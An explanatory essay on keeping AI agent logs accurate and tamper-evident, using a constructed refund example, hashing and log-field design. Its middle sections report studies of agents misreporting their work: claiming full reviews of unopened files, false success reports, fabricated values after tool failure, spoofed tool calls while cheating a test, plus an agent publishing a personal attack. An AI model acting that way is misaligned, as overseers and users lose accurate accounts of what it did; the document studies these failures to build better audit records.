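# Keeping AI system logs consistent with real events and with outside records

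## The event, the system's log and the outside record

A system log is a record of what an AI system did, kept by the system itself, the software around it or the organisation running it. Programmers mostly built such logs to find bugs. Once a system can move money, send email or brake a car, the logs also matter because people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong. According to the encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it also becomes harder to work out who is responsible as the system gets more complex.

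The event is what the AI system did in the world, whether or not anything recorded it. The system log is the operator's record of that event. Some organisations also lodge a fingerprint of the log, called an anchor, with a party they do not control, so that they cannot rewrite the log later without being detected.

When these accounts conflict, people tend to confuse whether anyone has changed the record since the system wrote it with whether the record was true and complete at the time. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the system wrote them, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. A log can have both properties and still contain false entries. Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, ask that records be sound (the recorded facts really happened) as well as complete and tamper-proof.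 Cryptography mostly helps against tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do and anchoring the record on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal. It protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all of them will.

### A refund of $1,800

In this constructed example, a shop uses an AI agent to deal with customer complaints. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent broadly, as any system that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. The shop's agent fits this definition because it can issue refunds on its own. The shop is the operator, the organisation that runs the system and usually holds its log. The harness sits between the agent and the payment company. It is the software that runs the agent, calls tools for it and usually writes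 the log.

One afternoon a customer asks for a $180 refund. The agent enters 1800 in the payment tool, and $1,800 leaves the shop's account. The agent then writes in its closing message to the customer that it has refunded $180, and the harness copies that amount from the message into the log entry. At five o'clock the shop's software computes a hash of the entry and sends the hash to an outside company, which stores it with the date. A week later the bookkeeper finds the account $1,620 short.

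A hash is a short string computed from data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 64 characters. Changing one digit of the input produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from its hash or to find two inputs with the same hash.

The bookkeeper's auditor hashes the log entry again and compares the result with the anchor, the hash that the outside company holds. The two match, which shows that the entry is the same as it was at five o'clock, but not how much money left the account. The anchor is 64 characters derived from the log and contains no amount or customer, so anyone with the log can compare it with the anchor, but not the anchor directly with the event.

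The shop could also have signed the $180 entry, but the entry would still have been wrong even with a valid signature. A signer computes a digital signature from the data with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this text. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) build an audit system on signed messages and have to assume that nobody steals the keys. They also accept that harmful content will pass verification if an insider signs it with a valid key. The system then attributes the content to the insider, as they intend.

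### Five ways the accounts can agree or differ

Three accounts can agree or differ in five ways, and the table shows all five for the refund. The payment is $1,800 in every case, but the amount in the log entry now and the amount in it when the software computed the hash vary. The event is over, so people can only learn about it from the traces it left. "Bank" stands for any trace of the payment that the shop's own software did not write.

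| Pattern | Money paid | Log entry now | Entry when hashed | Log against anchor | Log against bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 | match | match |
| Event differs from a matching log and anchor | $1,800 | $180 | $180 | match | mismatch |
| Log alone differs | $1,800 | $180 | $1,800 | mismatch | mismatch |
| Anchor alone differs | $1,800 | $1,800 | $180, or $1,800 in another format | mismatch | match |
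| All differ | $1,800 | $180 | $1,080 | mismatch | mismatch |

An auditor who compares the log with the event and with the outside record can't tell whether only the log differs or all three differ from one another, because both comparisons show a mismatch in either case. Comparing the outside record directly with the event would distinguish the two cases, but nobody can make that comparison.

When a system is working normally, the event, the log and the outside record all agree. For a refund, this agreement shows that the log entry is intact and gives the right amount. It doesn't show whether anyone approved the refund or whether the log omits other refunds.

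In the refund example as first told, the log and the anchor match each other but not the event. This usually happens because the entry was wrong when it was written. For example, the harness copied the agent's own summary, as here, or the payment company retried a transfer that had already gone through and the log shows only one. People can also write false entries on purpose. Only comparing the log with the bank's records exposes these errors. Anchoring doesn't help, and it may do some harm, because a false entry that passes a cryptographic check looks more trustworthy than it should.

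Only the log differs when somebody edits an entry after the software has hashed it. For example, a manager might change $1800 to $180 to hide the real amount from the bookkeeper. A database migration that cuts the amount field to three characters would make the same change by accident. Both checks fail in either case, so the auditor can't tell from them whether the change was deliberate.

If only the anchor differs, the log and the bank agree on $1,800 but the hash check fails. The most likely cause is probably reformatting. A software update might write 1800.00 instead of 1800, or put the date before the amount, which changes the hash but not the meaning. The shop may also have hashed the wrong file. A more worrying possibility is that the entry was $180 at five o'clock and somebody overwrote it with the correct figure after the bookkeeper complained. The log would then be accurate but no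 longer show the original error, which matters a lot if the dispute is about when the shop knew.

It usually takes two separate faults for all three to differ. For example, the harness might log $1,080 by mistake, and someone might later change that to $180. An auditor can sometimes tell this apart from a single later edit by replacing the $180 in the log entry with the bank's $1,800 and hashing the result. If the hash matches the anchor, the original entry read $1,800, because for practical purposes no other text gives that hash. The auditor can also hash an old backup of the entry. Testing the bank's figure requires every other character to be exactly right, so a failed match proves little; the amount may have been different, or the date may once have had another format. Even a successful match compares the anchor with text reconstructed from the bank's record.

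### When an account is missing

If no system durably records an event, a verifier has nothing to check, as *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out. This happens through ordinary carelessness in software. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when two processes wrote to the same log file at once, 9.66% of the records vanished without an error message. With eight processes, 31.32% did. Entries can also be lost when the log is read, because the software silently skipped malformed lines unless someone counted them separately. If the operator had already anchored an entry that later vanished, the anchor shows that some text existed and can confirm a copy if one turns up, but nobody can recover the text from the anchor itself.

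If the anchor is missing, there is only the operator's word that the log is unaltered. The anchor may be missing because nobody set up anchoring, a network fault blocked the upload, or the dispute arose before the next upload was due. A hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, does not solve this by itself, because someone who controls the whole chain can recompute it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example of a signed and chained log that passes verification even though its keeper could have rewritten it.

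A log can also record an event that never happened. If the harness writes "refunded $180" when it sends the request, and the payment company then declines it, the log and the anchor match even though no refund took place. Again, only the bank's record shows the error. ISA 315, the international auditing standard from which Zhao borrows, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). An auditor tests occurrence by tracing log entries to the bank's record, and completeness by tracing the bank's entries to the log.

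Zhao's case also includes an event with no log entry. A company's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Hashing the three logged entries does not help determine which of these happened. The fourth email was discovered only because the gateway kept a separate record.

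### What a gap does to responsibility

To hold someone answerable for the refund, an investigator has to establish that the payment happened, that this agent made it, that somebody authorised it, and when it took place. Each of these facts depends on a record, often a different one for each. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a similar list of what a defensible audit verdict must contain, which also includes whether the act complied with a stated policy and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. They argue that a verdict missing any element is incomplete or untrustworthy, and that no agent system can be accountable without the evidence to supply them all.

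The bank statement confirms that the refund occurred. Physical events are often harder to confirm. Kacianka and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot left alone for an hour in a room with a vase, which its owner later finds in pieces. The robot's log contains bumper hits. Hits on walls come about 30 seconds apart when the robot crosses the room and 5 seconds apart when it turns, so a hit after 15 seconds suggests the vase. But the robot could also have startled a cat, which then knocked the vase over. Even if the log is intact and every line is accurate, it may not show what broke the vase. An outside observer may not resolve the question either, since a witness may lie and a camera may miss a light earthquake. They write that "We do not know" may sometimes be the best answer available.

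Shared accounts and thin logs make it hard to tie an act to the system. *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) builds a formal model of a crash in which an Uber self-driving car hit a pedestrian, then deletes a single event, the detection of the pedestrian, from the car's logs. That leaves the collision, recorded under the chassis, and someone has to supply a separate causal analysis to establish the AI's part in the crash.

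Authorisation is probably the link that breaks most easily with agents, because they hand work to one another. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task. Blycha and colleagues similarly complain that the protocols through which agents now connect can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or what legal authority it acted under.

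In 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, wrote and published a personal attack on Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python library matplotlib, after Shambaugh rejected its code. Although the attack and the agent's account were both public, the operator remained unidentifiable for over a week, as Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) report in *No One to Blame*. Shambaugh later wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator had come forward anonymously. The operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

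Time, one of the four links, becomes important when a rule changes. Suppose the shop raised the agent's refund limit from $200 to $2,000 at three o'clock on the day of the refund. If the agent issued the refund at 2:58, it broke the limit, and the person to question is whoever built the control that should have stopped it. If the agent issued it at 3:02, the refund was within the limit, and the person to question is whoever raised the limit. A server clock that is five minutes off can therefore shift the blame from one person to the other.

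### Missing evidence and missing blame

Philosophers use "responsibility gap" for a different problem, which better records would not solve. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. He then describes a vehicle on Mars that learns as it drives. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores an image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole, although the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered after landing. Matthias's argument would still hold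 if everyone involved had a perfect recording of every image and estimate. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face cases where nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think this treats several problems as one. Matthias's worry is what they call the culpability gap, where something goes wrong and everyone has a legitimate excuse. They add a moral accountability gap, where people can no longer explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor relies on a diagnosis that no one can explain. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software. The active responsibility gap concerns preventing future harm. Designers and users may not know their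 obligations to prevent it, or may lack the ability or motivation to meet them.

Records help with some of these four gaps more than others. They help most with culpability, since a log can show what someone knew and when, and a public body can use them to explain what it did. They help the doctor less, because a record of a system's conclusion may not include the reasons for it. They do little to make a designer care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "solutionism", the belief that a new technical or legal tool will close the gaps without any change in how people and institutions behave. Their warning would apply to a logging scheme sold as the answer to accountability.

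Others doubt that the culpability gap is much of a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a reply by Simpson and Müller, who note that bridges sometimes collapse with nobody at fault, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the wider debate into people who doubt such gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern, and people who are concerned, only some of whom are hopeful that the gaps can be filled. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes furthest, offering a proof that accountability is impossible for groups of humans and agents under formally specified conditions. How much that matters for a single refund depends on whether those conditions hold in the shop.

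Nguyen and colleagues also argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible however hard people try, and they find 17 of their 20 conditions for this in the OpenClaw case. But the most striking feature of that case, the operator's hidden identity, looks more like a problem of missing evidence. A register linking agents' accounts to people would have identified the operator. Nguyen and colleagues could answer that such a register changes the arrangement, and that their claim covers only arrangements that stay as they are. That is fair, but it still leaves a large role for record-keeping.

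In practice, a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes can look identical to a gap in the log. A rough test is whether a perfect record would change the answer about who was responsible. The shop's manager insists that nobody could have foreseen an agent paying out ten times the right sum, and perhaps nobody could. But suppose the log once held three earlier refunds with the same error, and the manager had read them. Those entries would disprove the manager's claim. If they have been lost, nothing in the log contradicts the manager, and what looks like a responsibility gap may only be missing log entries.

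## What to record, and why an agent's own report is not enough

The shop's log shows $180 because the harness took the amount from the agent's closing message. Four studies from 2026, each in a different setting, measured how often agents describe their own work inaccurately, and the results are a good reason to take the amount from another source.

### Reviews of unopened files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents long but feasible review tasks and compared what each agent opened with what it reported. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. In the three code scenarios, an agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews the configuration of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files), or decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In the two text scenarios,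 it vets 240 mathematical proofs or turns 519 documents from a software team's backlog into a planning brief. The prompts asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to lie.

The researchers tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, and ran in their makers' own command-line tools, as they would for a paying customer. The other four were open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files, and ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. Every set of files fitted within the proprietary models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

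A program, with no model involved, used the transcript of each agent's tool calls to determine which files the agent had read. It counted a file as touched if the agent had received at least one line that appeared in no other file. Seeing only the file's name did not count. Even by this lenient measure, agents touched every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. In the other 774 (67.9%), they left at least one file entirely unread.

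An agent that skips files can still report honestly by disclosing the gap, and agents did so in 152 of the incomplete runs (19.6%). In 213 (27.5%), the report left out the gap without claiming a full review, which Smyth and colleagues call an omission. In 409 (52.8%), the report explicitly claimed a complete reading, an overclaim. Omissions and overclaims together made 80.4% of the incomplete runs misleading. Across models, this share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

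In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Omissions can be harder to catch. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents. Grok-4.6 overclaimed in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in 54 it didn't mention that the run was incomplete, so an auditor who looked only for false statements would have rated it well.

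The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Runs that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, against 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Unread files explain most of the difference, and the false claim probably didn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the rest. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many of them came from the proof scenario, where the defects were hard to spot. But readers of those admissions would at least know to check the remaining files, unlike readers of a claim of full coverage.

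A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete runs into admissions, omissions and overclaims. The researchers gave it the agent's final reply, any saved report, and the program's list of touched and untouched files, but not the transcript, the files themselves or the raw tool output. It therefore judged only the wording of the report, not whether the agent had read a file. When the researchers gave it the same material eight times for each run, all eight verdicts matched in 91.1% of runs. Most of the disagreement was over whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, which doesn't affect the 80.4%. Repetition tests only consistency, though, and people might classify some runs differently.

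In a further 1,200 runs, six of the models either had to hand parts of the work to subagents (agents working under the main one) or had to do everything alone. Using subagents cut overclaims from 34.5% of all runs to 16.3%, largely because more of the reviews were complete. But among the incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This may be partly because the main agent based its report on its subagents' own reports.

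Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the scenarios demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mostly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. These rates therefore should not be applied to agent work in general. Still, the false reports are striking because they came from commercial tools with neutral prompts.

### False success, missing values and misplaced numbers

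*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent reports a task as done but the system's state shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent confirms a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it.

Most of the data came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Software checks each run by comparing the final database with the state it should have reached. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by their wording and checked a sample of 200 by hand. The hand check agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases. The agent had falsely reported success in 616 failed runs, which is 35.6% of the failures and about 6% of all runs.

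Agents falsely reported success in 45% of failures for the airline and 48% for the retailer, but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system directly. Perhaps agents make fewer false reports when someone else can check. Advani cautions that there was only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and that it may differ from the others in other ways.

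A second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps and then write "success" or "fail" into a status field. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they filled in the field. These were older models, GPT-4o and its contemporaries. Advani had to exclude two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. A status field that the agent fills in is part of the agent's own report, though a programmer building a log could easily mistake it for independent data.

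Another model reading the transcript may not catch an agent's false reports. Advani tested whether five models from 2024 and 2025, given several prompts, could tell false successes from real ones in tau2-bench. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident closing language misled them. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83, but when it flagged 10% of runs, half of those flags were false. Newer models may well do better, but checking the database is still easier than judging how sincere a closing message sounds.

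Agents also report values that they never received. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024 test items about fictional internal systems, with questions such as the balance of a given bank account. The model had to call a tool, which never returned a usable answer. In two of the eight failure types, the tool returned an error. In the other six, it returned the status "ok" with a value that was redacted, corrupted, out of date, cut off or otherwise unusable. The main analysis covers 688 items. It excludes the other 336 because the tool had never offered the requested field, so the model could have honestly refused to answer on those grounds.

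Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model in the study, gave a dishonest answer to 14.10% of the 688 items under a typical operator's prompt. All but one of these answers asserted a value that the tool's reply did not support, and the other gave an invented reason for declining. The rate was zero when the tool's reply stated that it had failed, and 45.3% when the tool returned "ok" with a redacted value. So the model reported failures accurately when they were explicit, but often asserted an unsupported value when it had to infer the failure.

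The remedy Sethi and colleagues tested was an instruction added to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to output "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", choosing FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 items improving and one getting worse. Adding the instruction to the prompts of three existing agent frameworks reduced their rates from between 12% and 28% to roughly 4% to 6%. The instruction is easy enough to add that most operators should probably try it. However, every tool call in the benchmark failed, so these results don't show how often the instruction would make a model report FAILED after a good reply. The status line is also still the model's own report.

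In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. They checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand against the agents' result files. After they excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 211 remained, of which 158 were traceable to the right result and 53 were not. Only 6 of those 53 were missing from the files. The other 47 were in the files, but the papers presented them as something else. One paper gave a standard deviation as an error rate, and another credited the new method with the baseline's score. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57 when the only match in the files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers found that such mislabelled numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

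This defeats the obvious automatic check, searching the files for the reported number, which accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer judge than Advani's, still accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers when shown the best-matching entries alongside each claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did better with a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the file. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so someone should look into a failed check before accusing anyone.

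### Log the action as data and the narrative as narrative

None of the four studies tests the shop's fault directly. The refund agent did act, and its tool worked, but it reported the wrong amount. The closest match may be in Smyth and colleagues' proof scenario, where agents that approved a faulty proof had often restated the faulty step in its correct form, describing the proof they expected instead of the one they had. The refund agent may have made a similar mistake when it reported $180, the amount the customer had asked for.

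The studies also leave gaps that matter to an operator. They used sandboxes, simulations or released files, with no real customer or money at stake. In each, the researchers had a trustworthy record of what had happened, which an operator in a dispute may lack. Most of the rates describe work that had already gone wrong, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of reports on successful work. None of the studies measured how often harnesses copy an agent's words into the log as fact.

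Even so, it seems clear that the log should take actions and their effects from the software that carried them out, and store the agent's description separately, labelled as a description. If an agent tells a customer that it refunded $180 when it did not, "Refund: $180" would be a false log entry. The log should instead contain "The agent wrote to the customer that it had refunded $180", which is true and useful because the customer may later rely on that message. Sending the message was also an action, so the log should record it, including its text.

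Whether a log entry counts as data depends on who wrote it, not on its format, as AppWorld's status field shows. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, into agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. If an agent can write into its own transcript, a line that looks like a tool call may just be part of the agent's own account. A harness should therefore log each call at the point where it makes the call, and record which component supplied each field. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent traces, likewise treats how a record was produced as separate from how it is protected against modification. The harness is the operator's own software, so logging there protects the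 log from the agent but not from the operator.

### The refund in eight fields

*Agent Flight Recorder* lists eight fields to record for each event, which follow an action from the model's proposal to its result. The table fills them in for the refund, assuming it went through at 3:02, just after the shop raised the agent's limit to $2,000.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|---|
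| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Refund tool, amount 1800 |
| Policy check | The rules applied, their verdicts and the policy version | Limit of $2,000, version in force from 3:00; allowed |
| Approval | Who approved, what they saw on screen, and when | None; the policy required none |
| Execution | The exact command that the software sent | Request to pay $1,800, sent at 3:02 with reference R-4471 |
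| Effects | The reply, the change made, or the error | Payment company's reply: $1,800 paid, with its own transaction number |
| Context | The sources used, with their hashes, and the environment | Customer's message asking for $180; order record for $180; live system |
| Code | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | Version of the agent and of the refund tool |
| Delegation | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None; a customer's message started the task |

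With these entries, the bookkeeper can find the error in a few minutes. The amount is 180 in the context field and 1800 in the intent field, so it changed when the model wrote the tool call. The software passed on the amount in the tool call, and the payment company paid it. The policy check entry shows why the payment was allowed, and the bookkeeper can use its version number to find who raised the limit that afternoon.

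In this design, "intent" means only the proposed action, though a lawyer might take it for a state of mind. The context field is easy to neglect because it describes what came before the action, but without it the log would show a consistent $1,800 from start to finish and no sign of a mistake. The code field would matter if the refund tool had changed that week. If another agent had passed the complaint to this one, the delegation field would identify that agent and the matching event in its log, and record how much authority that agent had handed over.

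The two entries that begin with "none" should be recorded explicitly. A blank approval field could mean that nobody approved the refund or that the software failed to record an approval, and the difference may determine who is at fault. Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a test where the designers had planted failures, a text search for policy checks returned 79 events, one of them relevant, while a lookup in the policy field returned only that one.

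### Request, execution and effect

Intent, execution and effects are worth recording in separate fields, because a single "refund" field would hide the minority of cases in which their amounts differ.

Suppose the model had correctly proposed $180, and a bug in the refund tool had moved the decimal point. The intent field would then show 180 and the execution field 1800. If the log had only one amount field, a reader would either see 180 and miss the overpayment, or see 1800 and attribute the programmer's mistake to the model. A control that caps refunds at the limit produces the opposite pattern, a large request with a small payment, and the log should show that the control worked.

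A request's execution and its effects can differ. The software might send a request for $1,800 that the payment company declines, so no money leaves the account. Or the company might pay but its reply might get lost, so the harness tries again and the company pays twice. The execution field would then hold two requests, while the effects field might hold only the second reply. If a request is marked as completed but its effects field is empty, money may have moved without confirmation. The harness should enter "unknown" in that field rather than assume that the payment succeeded or failed.

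The worst cases Sethi and colleagues found were replies marked "ok" that contained nothing usable, and they propose converting such replies into explicit errors before the model sees them. For the refund, the harness could require an amount and a transaction number before it writes "paid". The effects field would then be as reliable as the payment company's reply, but it would still be the shop's copy of that reply, so the bank's own record remains a separate check.

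### One identifier for every record of the refund

At the end of the week, the bookkeeper has a log entry for $180 and a bank entry for $1,800. The entries could describe the same refund with one amount wrong, which is the obvious reading, or two refunds, a $180 payment that never went out and an $1,800 payment missing from the log. The bookkeeper can't tell which from the amounts, because they differ in either case. The times may not help much either if the shop makes many refunds in an afternoon.

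A correlation identifier solves this. The software creates the identifier once for an action and attaches it to every record of that action, as with R-4471 in the table. The shop sends it to the payment company as a reference, so it appears on the company's statement, and includes it in the policy check and any approval. The bookkeeper can then join the records without comparing amounts. Matching on values is unreliable even when nobody has made a mistake. In one of the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked, the number 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and the best match was a configuration setting.

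Zhao uses a constructed case to show the problem with omitting a correlation identifier. A company requires a person to approve certain outgoing emails. For one email, the agent's log names no approval and has no correlation identifier, and the company has lost the approval server's log for that hour. No surviving record shows an approval, but one may have existed, so Zhao leaves the verdict open. The identifier alone would not have recovered the lost log, but it would have let an investigator connect the email to any other trace of the approval that turned up. Zhao advises the company to log an identifier for every email sent.

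The same concern appears in a draft on audit architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. According to the draft, existing audit systems often record isolated events, but auditing an agent requires linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution.

### Leaving out the amount

Another IETF draft, AIMS (AI Identity Management System), describes how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. It replaced *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) after an IETF working group had adopted that document. AIMS lists the minimum contents of an audit record. API Evangelist, a website that catalogues software interface standards, mentions the agent's identifier, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the decision, a correlation identifier, and any risk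 information behind the decision. Zhao counts seven minimum fields and points out that the record must include the action requested but may omit the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

For the refund, an entry that meets the minimum could read: "refund agent, acting for the shop, payment tool, refund, allowed, R-4471". A correct refund of $180 or a refund to a stranger's account would produce the same entry apart from the reference, because the entry omits the call's arguments, which include the amount and the recipient. The shop could store a hash of the entry with an outside company to secure it against later changes, but the entry would still lack the disputed amount.

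The bookkeeper could use the identifier, R-4471, to find the $1,800 refund on the payment company's statement. But the statement gives only the amount paid, so nobody could tell whether the model had submitted that amount or the refund tool had changed it. If a manager had clicked "approve" on this refund, the log would show only that the manager approved a refund, so the manager could say that the screen had shown $180.

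Arguments often contain names, account numbers or the text of private messages, so a standard that forced every operator to keep them all would create a privacy problem. AIMS is also unfinished and sets only a minimum, so operators can record more, and some will have statutory logging duties in any case. Still, the amount and the recipient are the most important things for a payment log to record. Zhao suggests that AIMS could add such arguments to its minimum, noting that OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, asks for them in its list of risks for AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* addresses the privacy problem by encrypting the full contents of each event and storing them apart from the log, which holds only their hash and some basic details.

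Another draft, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), proposes a format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the class of action, its outcome and a level of trust. Requiring the outcome makes it easier to establish whether a refund went through. A class such as "payment" would still not give the amount, so an operator who adopts any of these formats should check where it records an action's arguments.

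### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator has to decide whether to log that text. *Agent Flight Recorder* records the action the model proposed but deliberately omits the reasoning. It argues that reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

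An agent's reasoning text can also mislead readers. In Advani's study, the model with the highest rate of false success on tau2-bench was a reasoning model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which claimed success in 79% of the tasks it failed. In its reasoning, it explained why the action should have worked and then turned to informing the customer, without checking the state of the system. An investigator who read this reasoning might become more confident that a refund had been issued when it had not.

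An agent's reasoning is worth keeping because it sometimes contains facts found nowhere else. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an evaluation in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all. A list of the runs would have revealed the selection, but the transcripts also showed that the agents were aware of it. In the shop, the reasoning might show that the model misread "$180.0" as 1800, which would help a programmer prevent another such refund.

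Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an outcome from what evidence supports it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Reasoning text is at best a clue to what influenced the agent, and it is not evidence of how much money left the account. If the reasoning mentions $180 and the effects field shows $1,800, the shop has paid $1,800. An operator whose contract allows it should probably keep the reasoning text for a limited time, with restricted access, in a field marked as the model's own words.

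## Hashing and chaining entries so that later changes show

Suppose the shop has fixed its harness, so that the log entry for refund R-4471 correctly shows $1,800. A manager who wants it to show $180 can still edit the file. Hashing and chaining let someone who checks the log detect the change, but they don't prevent it. Like anchoring, they also don't detect an entry that was false when it was first written.

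The harness first puts each entry into one exact form, then hashes it, then includes that hash when computing the next entry's hash. A mistake in the first step makes the other two unreliable.

### One exact form for each entry

A hash function works on bytes and ignores what they mean. Much software stores log entries as JSON, a text format made of named values, and JSON allows many spellings of the same data. The harness might write part of the refund entry like this:

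`{"amount":1800,"ref":"R-4471"}`

If the auditor's software loads that entry and saves it again, the result might be:

`{"ref": "R-4471", "amount": 1800.00}`

Any program that reads the two versions gets the same amount and reference. But the first is 30 bytes long and the second is 36, and SHA-256 gives them unrelated hashes. Just saving the file therefore makes the auditor's check fail.

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, gives rules for converting JSON data to one standard form before hashing. The software removes the spaces between elements, sorts the property names, writes every number in a fixed way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encodes the text as UTF-8. Both versions of the refund then become the 30-byte version, so their hashes match.

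Some ambiguities remain. Unicode can represent the "é" in a customer's name as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The scheme doesn't convert between the two, so a database that does will change the hash. Long numbers are more dangerous because somebody could swap one for another without changing the hash. The scheme treats numbers as double-precision values, which can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion, so the transaction numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 produce identical text. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as text, in quotation marks. They also forbid using a name twice in one object, because one program might read `{"amount":180,"amount":1800}` as $180 and another as $1,800.

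*Agent Flight Recorder* instead uses deterministic CBOR, a binary format with fixed rules for ordering names and encoding numbers. The two forms of "é" still encode differently. A simpler approach is to keep the exact bytes that the harness hashed and never regenerate them. This works as long as no later software reformats the file, and it's probably the safest choice for a small operator.

### What the hash function must withstand

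The manager's edit would go unnoticed if the $180 entry had the same hash as the $1,800 entry. A hash function has second-preimage resistance if nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash as a given one. This property protects an honestly written entry from someone who wants to replace it later.

Collision resistance is a stronger requirement, which means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash, even when free to choose both. A log needs it when the person who writes the entries might cheat. Without it, a programmer at the shop could prepare two versions of an entry, one for $1,800 and one for $180, and adjust some meaningless filler in each until the hashes matched. The programmer would log the first and swap in the second if a dispute arose.

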